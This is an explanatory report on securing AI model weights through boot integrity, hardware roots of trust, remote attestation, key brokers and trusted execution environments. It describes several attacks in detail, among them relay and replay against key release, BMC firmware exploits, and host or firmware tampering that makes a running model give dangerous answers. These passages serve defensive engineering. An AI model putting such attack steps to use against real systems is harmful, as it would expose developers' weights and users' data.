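A chain of trust can respond to altered code in two ways. In *verified boot*, each stage checks the next against a signature or an approved hash and refuses to run it if the check fails. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next, records the hash (called a *measurement*) and runs the code regardless. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* draws the same distinction but calls verified boot "secured boot".

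Verified boot blocks unsigned code without help from another machine, but it accepts anything with a valid signature. Unless the device also rejects old versions, it will run a signed three-year-old loader that has a flaw. Measured boot can distinguish that loader from the current one because their hashes differ. But it doesn't block code by itself, and somebody has to update the list of acceptable measurements whenever firmware changes. Servers often use both methods, verified boot to block unsigned code and measured boot to show which signed code ran.

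The record needs protection from the code it describes. An altered loader would otherwise start, find the unfavourable entry and replace it with a better one. Security chips prevent this by keeping the record in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition follows one rule:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine resets. Suppose the root of trust then measures the firmware, the firmware measures the loader, and the loader measures the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The table compares a normal start with one in which an intruder has altered the loader. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

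| Step | Honest start | Start with an altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0000 | 0000 |
| Root measures firmware | H(0000 \|\| 7c1e) = 91ab | H(0000 \|\| 7c1e) = 91ab |
| Firmware measures loader | H(91ab \|\| 3f20) = 5de8 | H(91ab \|\| d874) = e06c |
| Loader measures kernel | H(5de8 \|\| a95b) = 42f7 | H(e06c \|\| a95b) = 1b93 |

The unaltered firmware records the altered loader's hash before the loader runs, so the register already holds e06c when the loader takes control. The loader can record the approved kernel's hash and then run a different kernel, but the register must still end at 42f7 for the substitution to go undetected.

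To reach 42f7 in one step, the loader would have to find some input x for which H(e06c || x) = 42f7. The honest start produced 42f7 from a different input, 5de8 || a95b. The loader would therefore need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find for a sound hash function. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the register would first have to reach 5de8, before that 91ab, and before that zero. Only a reset returns it to zero, and a reset starts the machine again from the root of trust, which repeats the measurements.

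The register's value also depends on the order of the stages, because hashing A and then B gives a different result from hashing B and then A. The machine usually keeps an ordinary list of everything it measured as well. An intruder can edit that list, but anyone who recalculates the value from the edited list will get a result that doesn't match the register.

This holds only if the first measurement is accurate. An intruder who can rewrite the code that makes it can have that code record the approved firmware's hash and load something else, and every later value will look correct. The code that makes the first measurement should therefore be stored in unchangeable memory or checked by a chip before it runs. The register also reflects only the code as it was loaded, so its value doesn't change if an intruder exploits a kernel flaw an hour later.

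### Where designers put the root

The *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is the most familiar chip with such registers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains its standard. A TPM may be a separate chip or a program in a protected part of another processor. Regenscheid describes it as a security coprocessor that can store and use keys and measurements. It can also *seal* a key, releasing it only when the registers hold chosen values. A server could use this to withhold its disk encryption key unless it followed an approved start-up sequence. The TPM records the hashes it receives but doesn't inspect the boot firmware itself, so it relies on trustworthy code elsewhere to make the first measurement.

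The *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), also from the Trusted Computing Group, suits components too small or cheap to have a TPM. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret, U. After a reset, the hardware combines U with a measurement of the first code to produce a new secret:

S₁ = F(U, H(first code))

The chip uses a function F, which nobody can feasibly reverse, to compute a secret S₁ from its own secret U and the first code to run. The hardware then blocks access to U until the next reset. The first code uses S₁ to derive a secret for the second code in the same way, and each later stage does the same for the next. If an intruder changes the first code, the chip computes a different S₁, and every later secret changes too. The altered firmware can't obtain the original's keys, so it can't authenticate as the original.

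A legitimate update also changes the keys, so designers keep the first layer small and rarely change it. That layer can then provide a stable identity and certify the keys of newer firmware above it. The attestation glossary in NVIDIA's networking documentation lists both DICE and the company's Platform Security Controller, an embedded security engine.

Titan, a separate chip that Google introduced in 2017 for its own servers, checks a machine's boot firmware before the main processor can run it. This protects the first instructions the processor runs, which a TPM can't do alone. Because Google designed the chip itself, it depends less on the manufacturers of its other components, but outsiders can't examine the design as Google can.

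OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes a design for a similar chip. The non-profit company lowRISC manages the project. Anyone can review the published logic and firmware, though a buyer still has no easy way to confirm that a particular chip matches them. In February 2025, Google announced that the chipmaker Nuvoton had begun producing OpenTitan silicon for commercial use.

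Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust. Manufacturers build it as a block of circuits within a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Because the root of trust sits inside the chip whose firmware it measures, there are no exposed wires between them for an attacker to tap. Caliptra uses DICE to give the chip an identity.

Caliptra covers only part of what SP 800-193 recommends. According to Lattice's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)*, Caliptra supports secure boot and attestation, while other devices or services handle update, protection and recovery. Lattice sells a chip for those other tasks and demonstrates it working with several Caliptra-enabled devices. A GPU with Caliptra inside may therefore need help from the server's board to recover from damaged firmware.

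Open designs for the board's part are less mature. *Firmware Resiliency*, from the open platform root of trust project OpenPRoT, summarises NIST's three principles, but its sections on the platform and connected devices are marked "TBD".

| Design | Where it sits | What it anchors | What it leaves to other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Separate chip, or protected firmware | The boot record and sealed keys | The first measurement and blocking bad boot code |
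| DICE | Inside a device, often a small one | An identity tied to the device's code | Recovery and most policy decisions |
| Titan | Separate chip on Google's boards | The first boot firmware | Checks on software that loads later |
| OpenTitan | Separate chip, or part of a larger one | Depends on the product, often secure boot and identity | Integration with the rest of the server |
| Caliptra | Inside a processor, GPU or similar chip | Measurements and identity of that chip's firmware | Update, protection and recovery for the platform |

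Every design ultimately relies on an assumption. NIAP's profile assumes that roots of trust have no malicious capabilities, "as their integrity cannot be verified". It also assumes that the manufacturer's main signing key is secure, that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery and that administrators act in the organisation's interest. The last assumption fits poorly with zero trust, which treats a malicious insider as a normal threat. An AI developer that buys a certified server must still limit what its own administrators can do.

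### When the signature algorithm has to change

Code in permanent memory resists tampering but can't be repaired, so Regenscheid's draft asks manufacturers to weigh this trade-off before putting code there. The same trade-off applies to keys. If attackers steal a manufacturer's signing key, they can sign malicious firmware that every device will accept until its key store changes. An updatable key store lets the manufacturer replace the key but gives attackers another target. The draft encourages manufacturers that choose a fixed store to plan for the signing key being disclosed. A server may also have no internet connection while it starts, so NIAP accepts that the server sometimes can't check whether a certificate has been revoked.

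Replacing a signature algorithm is harder than replacing one key. Most existing roots of trust use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the manufacturer's private key from the public one and sign firmware with it. A chip designed today may remain in service for a decade or more, so its designers have to choose an algorithm before they know when such a computer will exist.

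The new signature algorithm has to be in the permanent code, or in some other part that firmware signed with the old algorithm can't change. If the permanent code checks the first firmware with the old algorithm, and that firmware checks everything else with the new one, an attacker who can forge the old signature can replace the first firmware with a version that skips the new check.

The new algorithms also need more room. NIST standardised two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. The strongest version of ML-DSA has a 4,627-byte signature and a 2,592-byte public key, while a comparable elliptic-curve signature and key take about 96 bytes each. To save space, the chip can store just a hash of the public key and receive the full key with the firmware, which SP 800-193 already allows. But it still needs room for the checking algorithm in its permanent code and for the larger signature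 in its start-up memory.

SLH-DSA and an older scheme called LMS rely only on hash functions, which quantum computers are expected to weaken much less. LMS has small public keys and simple checking code, so it suits permanent memory. But each LMS key consists of a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge a signature. The manufacturer's signing system must therefore keep track of which one-time keys it has used, even after a crash or a restoration from backup.

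Newer roots of trust have begun to support post-quantum signature schemes. OpenTitan's production chip supports secure boot with SLH-DSA, and the second generation of Caliptra adds ML-DSA. A chip can also require both a classical and a post-quantum signature on the same firmware, so an attacker must break both. This protects the firmware if a quantum computer breaks the older algorithm or if the newer one has an undiscovered weakness, but it requires more code and slows startup.

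The rules are changing more slowly than the designs. The US National Security Agency's 2022 plan calls for suppliers of national security systems to prefer quantum-resistant firmware signatures by 2025 and to use only those by 2030. Yet NIAP's 2026 profile still limits certificate checks to algorithms based on RSA and elliptic curves. A developer that wants its servers to last into the 2030s has to check which algorithms their permanent code supports, even if they are certified, because later updates can't add algorithms to that code.

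### Flaws in authentic firmware

Verified boot accepts firmware with a security flaw as long as the manufacturer signed it. This matters for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which have extensive control over a server and a network connection. NVIDIA's offensive security team analysed BMC firmware used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes how an attacker could remotely exploit BMC flaws in NVIDIA's DGX servers to install a lasting backdoor. The attacker could then control all software on the server, along with language models and their training data.

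Those were research findings, but attackers have also exploited a BMC flaw in practice. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. An attacker who could reach the management interface could bypass its login and gain administrator access, which was enough to install firmware or disable the server. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. CISA didn't say who the attackers were or what they did.

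A root of trust would not have blocked the initial attack, because the vulnerable firmware was authentic. It could have limited the damage if it refused unsigned replacements and, once the owner installed AMI's fix, prevented rollback to the vulnerable version. Zero trust helps earlier by placing an enforcement point in front of the management network, so that an ordinary laptop or server that has been compromised can't reach the BMC.

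### The NVIDIA and Eclypsium demonstration

Firmware attacks on AI servers can have aims other than stealing weights. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Eclypsium demonstrated how an attacker could change a model's behaviour by compromising the infrastructure it runs on. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that the compromise could affect the model and its reasoning while remaining invisible to traditional security controls. Lyngaas (2026) reported the same day, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, that an attack on the hardware could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

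According to Eclypsium's report, a running model depends on software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors, any of which could give an attacker a way to influence it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, gives the example of a model that writes code. A small change during operation could make it more likely to weaken security certificate checks or choose an unsafe software library, and a programmer might take the result for an ordinary mistake. Checking the hash of the stored weights wouldn't reveal the cause if the attacker changed only the copy in memory or the way the machine processed it.

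Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells firmware and hardware monitoring. Ten months before the demonstration, it announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA's participation makes the findings somewhat more credible, since the company had little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in the systems around its own chips. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often attackers attempt it or how much access they would need in a well-defended cluster. In later press coverage, *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites firmware bypasses, attacks on GPU memory and counterfeit chips as reasons to extend AI security below the software.

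Geller reports that the easiest target was the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, so an attacker may not need to touch the firmware. If the attacker installs an altered kernel and restarts the server, verified boot can block it, or measured boot can record it. If the attacker changes the kernel while it is running, neither method will detect the change, because both run only at startup. Regenscheid's draft makes additional integrity checks during operation optional, and they don't have to start from a root of trust.

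## How can a machine prove what it is running before it receives the key to the weights?

A machine uses remote attestation to prove what it is running. Protected hardware signs the measurements taken at start-up, and another computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If both checks pass, a *key broker*, a service that controls the decryption key for the weights, releases the key to the machine. This stops the thief in the earlier scoring example, because the thief's software can't produce the hardware's signature on a false measurement.

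### The roles in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for remote attestation. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The document defines roles rather than products, so one machine can fill several roles.

The *attester* is the machine that has to show what it is running. It produces *evidence*, which consists of claims about its hardware and software. A *verifier* checks the evidence and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party* uses that result to decide, for example, whether to release a key. In one of the document's use cases, a manufacturer puts a machine learning model in the devices it sells and wants to keep the model's details secret, possibly even from its customers. The device is the attester. The manufacturer's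 service is the relying party, and it releases the model or its key only after attestation succeeds.

A verifier needs outside information to judge evidence. It needs *endorsements*, statements in which someone, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the chip can measure software and sign the result. An endorsement might be a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. The verifier also needs *reference values* to compare with the measurements, such as the hashes of approved driver versions.

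Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first and receives a signed result that it can present to several relying parties. A passport avoids repeated checks, but the machine's state may change while the passport is still valid. For something as valuable as the key to a model's weights, a new check before each release is probably worth the delay.

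### What each signature proves

An attestation involves several signatures, and each supports a narrow claim.

| Signed item | Usual signer | What a valid signature shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Chip manufacturer | The chip's key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type | Whether this machine's owner may have the weights |
| Evidence | The chip | Someone with the chip's key signed these measurements | Whether an attacker has extracted the key, and whether the software is safe |
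| Reference value | Publisher of the software or firmware | The publisher approved code with this hash | Whether the code has flaws |
| Attestation result | Verifier | The verifier accepted the evidence under its policy | Whether the policy is sound and the verifier uncompromised |

A chip can be genuine without being authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. An AI developer has more reason to be careful, since a thief can buy a genuine server. The developer can have the verifier store the keys of particular chips, instead of trusting every chip the manufacturer endorses.

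A matching measurement shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE, points out that an approved application with an export function still has that function after attestation. Before adding a program's hash to the approved list, a reviewer has to check for ways it could write out readable weights or keys. Attestation then confirms that the machine loaded the reviewed version.

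### Releasing the key, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a server that another company operates. The server will decrypt the weights inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), the hardware-isolated area that confidential computing relies on. Not even the operating system or the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, can read its memory. The following sequence combines the flow in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with a protection against relay that Siddique describes:

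1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the program that will serve the model and writes a policy for releasing the key. Someone who copies the files from storage gets only unreadable data.
2. The server starts the program inside a TEE, and the hardware measures the software it loads. If the server's operator has *substituted* an altered version, its measurement will differ.
3. The program asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. This challenge blocks *replay*, in which an attacker sends evidence recorded from an earlier, honest start.
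4. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the public transport key, and the GPU signs its own report with the nonce. The GPU's report guards against the substitution of a GPU with its protections switched off.
5. The verifier follows each certificate back to the chip's manufacturer, which exposes an imitation chip. It checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate, to exclude chips or firmware with known weaknesses. It also compares the nonce with the one the broker sent, and the measurements with the reference values.
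6. If any check fails, the broker refuses. Otherwise it encrypts the model key with the public transport key and sends it. This blocks *relay*, in which an attacker passes off another machine's evidence as its own.
7. The program recovers the model key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Relay is harder to stop than replay because the attacker's evidence is genuine and fresh. Suppose a thief controls an unapproved server and can also send messages to an approved one. The thief asks the broker for the key, receives a nonce and forwards it to the approved server. That server returns evidence, which the thief passes to the broker. The evidence is valid because the chip is genuine, the measurement is on the list and the nonce is correct. If the broker then sent the key over the thief's connection, the thief would receive it.

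The transport key prevents this. In simplified form, the processor's evidence is:

evidence = Sign(chip key, measurement || H(nonce || public transport key))

The broker encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the private transport key can read it, and the private transport key never leaves the approved server's TEE. If the thief swaps in another transport key, the hash no longer matches the signed evidence. This defence requires the approved program to create its own transport keys. If the program requested signatures on keys supplied from outside, the thief could supply one and decrypt the model key.

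The nonce in the GPU's report shows that the report is recent, but not that the GPU is attached to this server. For that, the verifier must rely on the measured software in the TEE to collect the report from the GPU that software will use. An error in the software could allow a relay between GPUs even if both chips work correctly.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may record measurements when it starts and sign them much later. The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the broker sent the challenge, so a freshly signed report can still miss an intrusion that happened after start-up.

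Timestamps can replace nonces, but they need a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs can only read a clock that is outside their protection. A large fleet could instead use *epoch IDs*, markers that a central service sends to every machine at intervals. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each request, but a machine can reuse its evidence until the epoch ends.

### The key broker's place in a zero trust system

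The key broker serves as the policy engine in NIST's zero trust architecture. A separate verifier may carry out the technical checks, but the broker decides whether to release the key. The policy is enforced at decryption, because a program without the key can read the stored files but cannot use the model. The implicit trust zone shrinks from a data centre, or a whole server, to the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

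Brokers normally check attestation evidence against a list of conditions rather than scoring it, and they can add ordinary zero trust conditions, such as a limit on how many servers may run the model at once. The operator can make other controls depend on the same evidence. For example, in NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide to confidential containers, the attestation software also switches the GPU to a "Ready" state during attestation.

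Once a broker releases a key, it has no direct control over the weights the key unlocks, whereas NIST's gateway can close a connection at any time.

The broker is also an attractive target. An intruder who can edit its policy could add the hash of a program that exports the weights, and the broker would then release the key to that program even though every check worked as designed. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can require the verifier to attest itself before accepting the verifier's results. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an engineering post from a company that sells such systems, places the broker inside a confidential virtual machine. This protects the broker from the host's administrator, but someone still has to approve policy changes, and the developer should probably require approval from more than one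 person.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for developers who want to sell access to a model without running it themselves. An online service keeps the weights private, but customers must send it their data. Customers can avoid this by running a model with published weights, but then the developer can no longer keep the weights secret. NVIDIA's design aims to protect both the weights and the data by delivering encrypted weights to hardware that the customer controls.

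The design uses Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. Kubernetes groups programs into *pods*, which ordinarily share the host's operating system kernel. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how two open-source projects isolate the pods. Kata Containers puts each pod in its own small virtual machine, and Confidential Containers runs that virtual machine inside a TEE. The virtual machine, rather than the host, downloads and unpacks the program, so the host never handles a readable copy. A fixed security policy inside the virtual machine also blocks unauthorised commands from the host, such as an administrator's attempt to open a command line in the pod.

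When the pod needs the model key, an agent inside the virtual machine sends evidence to the Key Broker Service. The broker forwards it to an Attestation Service, which may consult NVIDIA's service about the GPU. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the key. In RATS terms, the evidence check follows the background-check model, and the token then serves as a short-lived passport.

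Giving each pod its own virtual machine also avoids a problem that Confidential AI had to solve. Its usual design protects a whole server as one unit, so two pods on the same server produce identical launch measurements even if they run different programs. A broker that relied on those measurements alone could give one pod another's secrets. Confidential AI therefore adds a workload identity and binds it to the evidence. It also withholds the key from a pod that runs the approved program with different start-up options, which matters because an option can change what a program does with the weights.

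In NVIDIA's flow, the supplier of the confidential computing software and the platform's operator register the reference values. If the operator might also steal the weights, the developer can't accept the operator's values without checking them. The developer could work out the expected measurements from software it has reviewed, or require its own approval for every reference value.

NVIDIA says the architecture doesn't protect against flaws in the application or guarantee that the service stays available, and that most physical attacks are out of scope. Settings that Kubernetes supplies, such as environment variables, remain untrusted unless the broker's system has sealed them. An approved program could therefore misbehave if it accepts a malicious setting from the host.

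### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for the terms on which a developer's weights may be decrypted. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the acceptable software measurements and hardware evidence. It is signed by both the developer and the *custodian*, which runs the key-release service. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it accepts. Otherwise, an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with the key request.

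| | NVIDIA's reference architecture | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The software and hardware for running a protected model on Kubernetes | A signed release policy and the rules for applying it |
| Who sets the terms | The developer writes the release policy; the software supplier and operator register reference values | The builder and custodian sign the accepted measurements together |
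| How the key travels | Over a secure channel into the protected virtual machine | Encrypted with a transport key that the evidence includes |
| After release | The operator can stop further releases | The program must renew its permission, or stop serving and wipe its key |
| Status | Version 1.0.0, for named hardware and software | Developer preview, before version 1.0 |

The two designs address different parts of the problem, and a developer could in principle use a WCM policy with a system like NVIDIA's. NVIDIA gives operators more detail on how to build the system, while WCM is more explicit about what the builder and custodian have agreed and what must happen after the key is released.

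Public tests of WCM so far cover its logic, but they use synthetic certificates and do not verify GPU signatures. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the reference software passes all 91 checks in the public test suite (32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth). Siddique says the checks cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the lineage of models derived from the original.

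The public demonstration runs the broker and the program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The run shows that the comparison of measurements works, but it involved no model weights, TEE or encrypted transport of the key.

OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to Pogorelec, the company found that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are more relevant because matching builds don't show that the software resists attack. An independent team could provide stronger evidence by repeating the exchange on real chips and attempting the replay, substitution and relay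 attacks. Even then, a broker couldn't distinguish a chip's own signature from one an attacker made with an extracted key.

### Keeping the reference values current

Any software update can change a measurement, so an update that makes a server safer may also stop it from receiving the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* covers updates to firmware, the host kernel, drivers, the virtual machine image and the serving program. The operator has to check that the new combination is supported, record and approve the new values, and only then allow the release of production keys. After an update to the broker or verifier, NVIDIA calls for tests with both acceptable and unacceptable evidence, because a broker that accepts everything would appear to work in normal use.

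If the list of reference values lacks the newest version, an uncompromised server can't restart its model after an update. If the list still contains an old version with a known flaw, a server rolled back to that version will produce valid evidence. NVIDIA advises keeping old values in case a virtual machine update fails and the operator has to roll back. To prevent old values from staying valid indefinitely, a developer could archive them and require separate approval to reactivate one.

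Accepting several versions of each component increases the number of reference values a verifier needs. Suppose a developer accepts three firmware versions, four drivers, two virtual machine images and two serving programs. If the verifier compares a single hash of the whole state, it needs 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 reference values. If the evidence lists each component separately, the verifier needs only 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 11, but it may accept a combination that nobody has tested. These numbers are invented, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 specify versions of at least nine software components. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support for particular configurations "changes quickly".

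A common format would let publishers send their reference values directly to verifiers. The IETF has been developing one, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in early 2026 according to Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. The format would reduce copying errors, but the developer would still have to decide which of a publisher's releases are safe enough for its weights.

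### Dependence on the chip maker

The chip's manufacturer has unusual control over this process. NVIDIA, for example, designs its GPUs and vouches for their keys. It also runs a service that publishes known-good states of firmware and drivers, another that reports whether certificates are still valid, and a third that can compare a device's evidence with the known-good values and return a signed pass or fail (NVIDIA, 2026).

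A broker's operator can depend less on the live services by using NVIDIA software that caches the company's reference values and certificate data for a verifier to use locally. But a cached copy may miss a recent revocation. NVIDIA's terms require companies that cache its output as part of their own product to publish how often they cache it and to pass on revocation notices promptly. Commercial use of the system also requires a paid licence, so the developer's access to the evidence depends partly on a contract.

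Local copies don't remove the need to trust NVIDIA's signatures. CENSUS Labs' *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* tested attestation on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. The basic process worked as expected, but the testers found that outsiders could not verify some firmware at the base of the chain of trust, and that the signing process concentrated trust in the manufacturers. A compromised or coerced manufacturer could endorse a key that belonged to no genuine chip, and a correctly working broker would accept it.

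Requiring evidence from both an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU helps somewhat, because a forger needs two valid sets of signatures. It doesn't fully protect against either manufacturer, because the weights pass through both chips in readable form and a hidden flaw in one may be enough to expose them.

### Weights on a customer's machines

A developer depends most on evidence of what a machine is running when a customer owns the hardware, because the developer can't inspect the building, choose the administrators or collect the server when the contract ends. Companies already sell this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies using its technology to protect proprietary weights and customers' data on premises.

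Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends two separate checks before releasing weights, keys or data to a machine in a customer's environment. Attestation shows whether the platform is acceptable. *Provenance*, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built, shows whether the model and its supporting files are acceptable. The release policy has to require both checks, because an approved platform can load a poisoned model and a compromised platform can run an authentic one.

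The user needs evidence too, because they will be sending private data to software they may not be allowed to inspect. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes mutual attestation, in which the developer verifies the TEE before releasing the key, and the user verifies that the TEE is running the approved model and serving program before sending any data. The user's check means little unless someone they trust has examined that program.

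Revocation becomes difficult once the server has loaded the weights, because a broker can refuse the next request but can't delete what is already in the customer's memory. Microsoft therefore describes the release as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. WCM similarly requires the program to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and wipe the key if it fails to renew.

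The length of the lease determines how quickly a revocation takes effect. With a one-hour lease, a server whose approval ends just after a renewal can keep running for almost 60 minutes. If revocations come at random times, the average delay is 30 minutes. A shorter lease reduces the delay, but a broker failure that lasts longer than the lease also stops every approved server.

A lease limits how long a customer can use the model, but it may not prevent theft. At 10 gigabits per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes, so an attacker who can already read the TEE's memory could finish well within the hour. Fresh evidence at each renewal may not reveal such an attacker.

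The lease also depends on the program keeping time and erasing its memory properly. The customer controls the host and may be able to delay a lease's expiry by slowing an outside clock that the TEE relies on. Siddique notes that WCM needs a suitable source of time, and that a change of status in the Python software doesn't show that a production system has wiped its memory. The wipe must cover the decrypted weights as well as the key, and developers have to test it on the actual hardware.

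None of these renewals can reach a site with no outside connection. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced support for running large models on customers' premises, even those that are fully disconnected. Its September guidance requires such sites to verify evidence and enforce policy locally, and advises them to postpone risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. The developer could place a broker at the site and have someone bring in updated revocation lists by hand, but a revocation would take effect only after the next delivery. A lease with a fixed end date would limit the delay if the site has a clock that the customer cannot change.

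## How are weights protected while the model is running?

Hardware protects a running model's weights by keeping them inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on the server's CPU and GPUs, and by encrypting them when they move between the two. Software inside a TEE can still read the weights, so the protection depends on which software runs there and what it sends out.

### The gap that a TEE fills

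Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but not while the model is running. To answer a prompt, a server has to multiply numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, and ordinary processors can do this only with decrypted numbers. *Homomorphic encryption* allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it can't yet deliver the scale and speed that AI models need. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor, and anyone who controls either can therefore read the decrypted weights in memory.

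A CPU's TEE closes this gap with encryption and access control. Current designs protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the CPU gives each of these machines a temporary key, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting or rearranging the virtual machine's memory, so the CPU also checks which virtual machine each block of memory belongs to.

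The three main designs differ mostly in which component does the managing that the hypervisor no longer can.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted manager | Firmware on a small security processor inside the chip | A module signed by Intel, running in a special CPU mode | A small monitor program, isolated from the hypervisor |
| How the CPU keeps the hypervisor out | A table recording the owner of each memory page | Page tables that only the module can edit | A table assigning each page to one of four "worlds" |
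| Memory encryption keys | One per virtual machine | One per virtual machine | Separate from the hypervisor's; one per virtual machine is an optional extension |

For most AI servers, the choice of CPU is between Intel and AMD. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends the newer SEV-SNP because it also protects against memory tampering. Arm publishes its design for other companies to build into their chips, and researchers have studied ways to extend it to GPUs.

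### Three parties with different interests

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic distinguish three parties who may not trust one another. The *model owner* wants to hide the weights and the model's architecture from the other two. The *data owner*, usually the user, wants to hide prompts and answers. The *service provider*, which runs the machines, wants to show that it can't see the other two parties' information. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* adds that the provider also has to protect its cluster from malicious code a customer might bring.

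A system can protect the weights without protecting the prompts. If the provider decrypts each prompt at the edge of its network and then passes it to the TEE, the weights stay hidden but the provider can read everything users type. To prevent this, the user's software has to encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Even then, the model owner's program could log prompts from inside the TEE, so the user needs some assurance about what that program does.

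Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the program's source code. They also want a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program and can confirm that the builder added nothing. Because every party can inspect the program, it can't contain the model owner's secrets. It has to be a generic loader that receives the encrypted weights and architecture separately.

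### What the weights depend on

The trusted computing base is larger than the word "enclave", a common name for a TEE, might suggest. In a typical GPU system it includes:

- the CPU and GPU, with their firmware and the keys fused into them
- the virtual machine's operating system kernel and GPU driver
- the serving program, along with libraries such as PyTorch
- the software that requests the model key and talks to the outside world

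The host's operating system, hypervisor, storage and network are outside the trust boundary. An attacker who controls them can shut the model down or copy encrypted files, but shouldn't be able to read the weights. Some trusted components are on other machines, including the service that releases the decryption key and the computers that build the serving program. An attacker who compromises a build computer could insert code that runs where the weights are readable.

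In principle, fewer components could need to be trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a single-TEE design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and the CPU passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's design uses two TEEs. The program on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so every component listed above must be trustworthy. A third approach attaches an accelerator with no confidential mode of its own to the CPU's TEE. Data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight".

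### From disk to GPU

On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, the weights take the following path:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights from storage into the confidential virtual machine.
2. The serving program receives the model key after attestation and decrypts the weights. Software in the virtual machine can now read them, while the CPU's memory encryption hides them from the host.
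3. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights again, under a session key that the driver and the GPU agreed at start-up. It places them in a *bounce buffer*, a shared area of memory that the GPU and the host can both reach.
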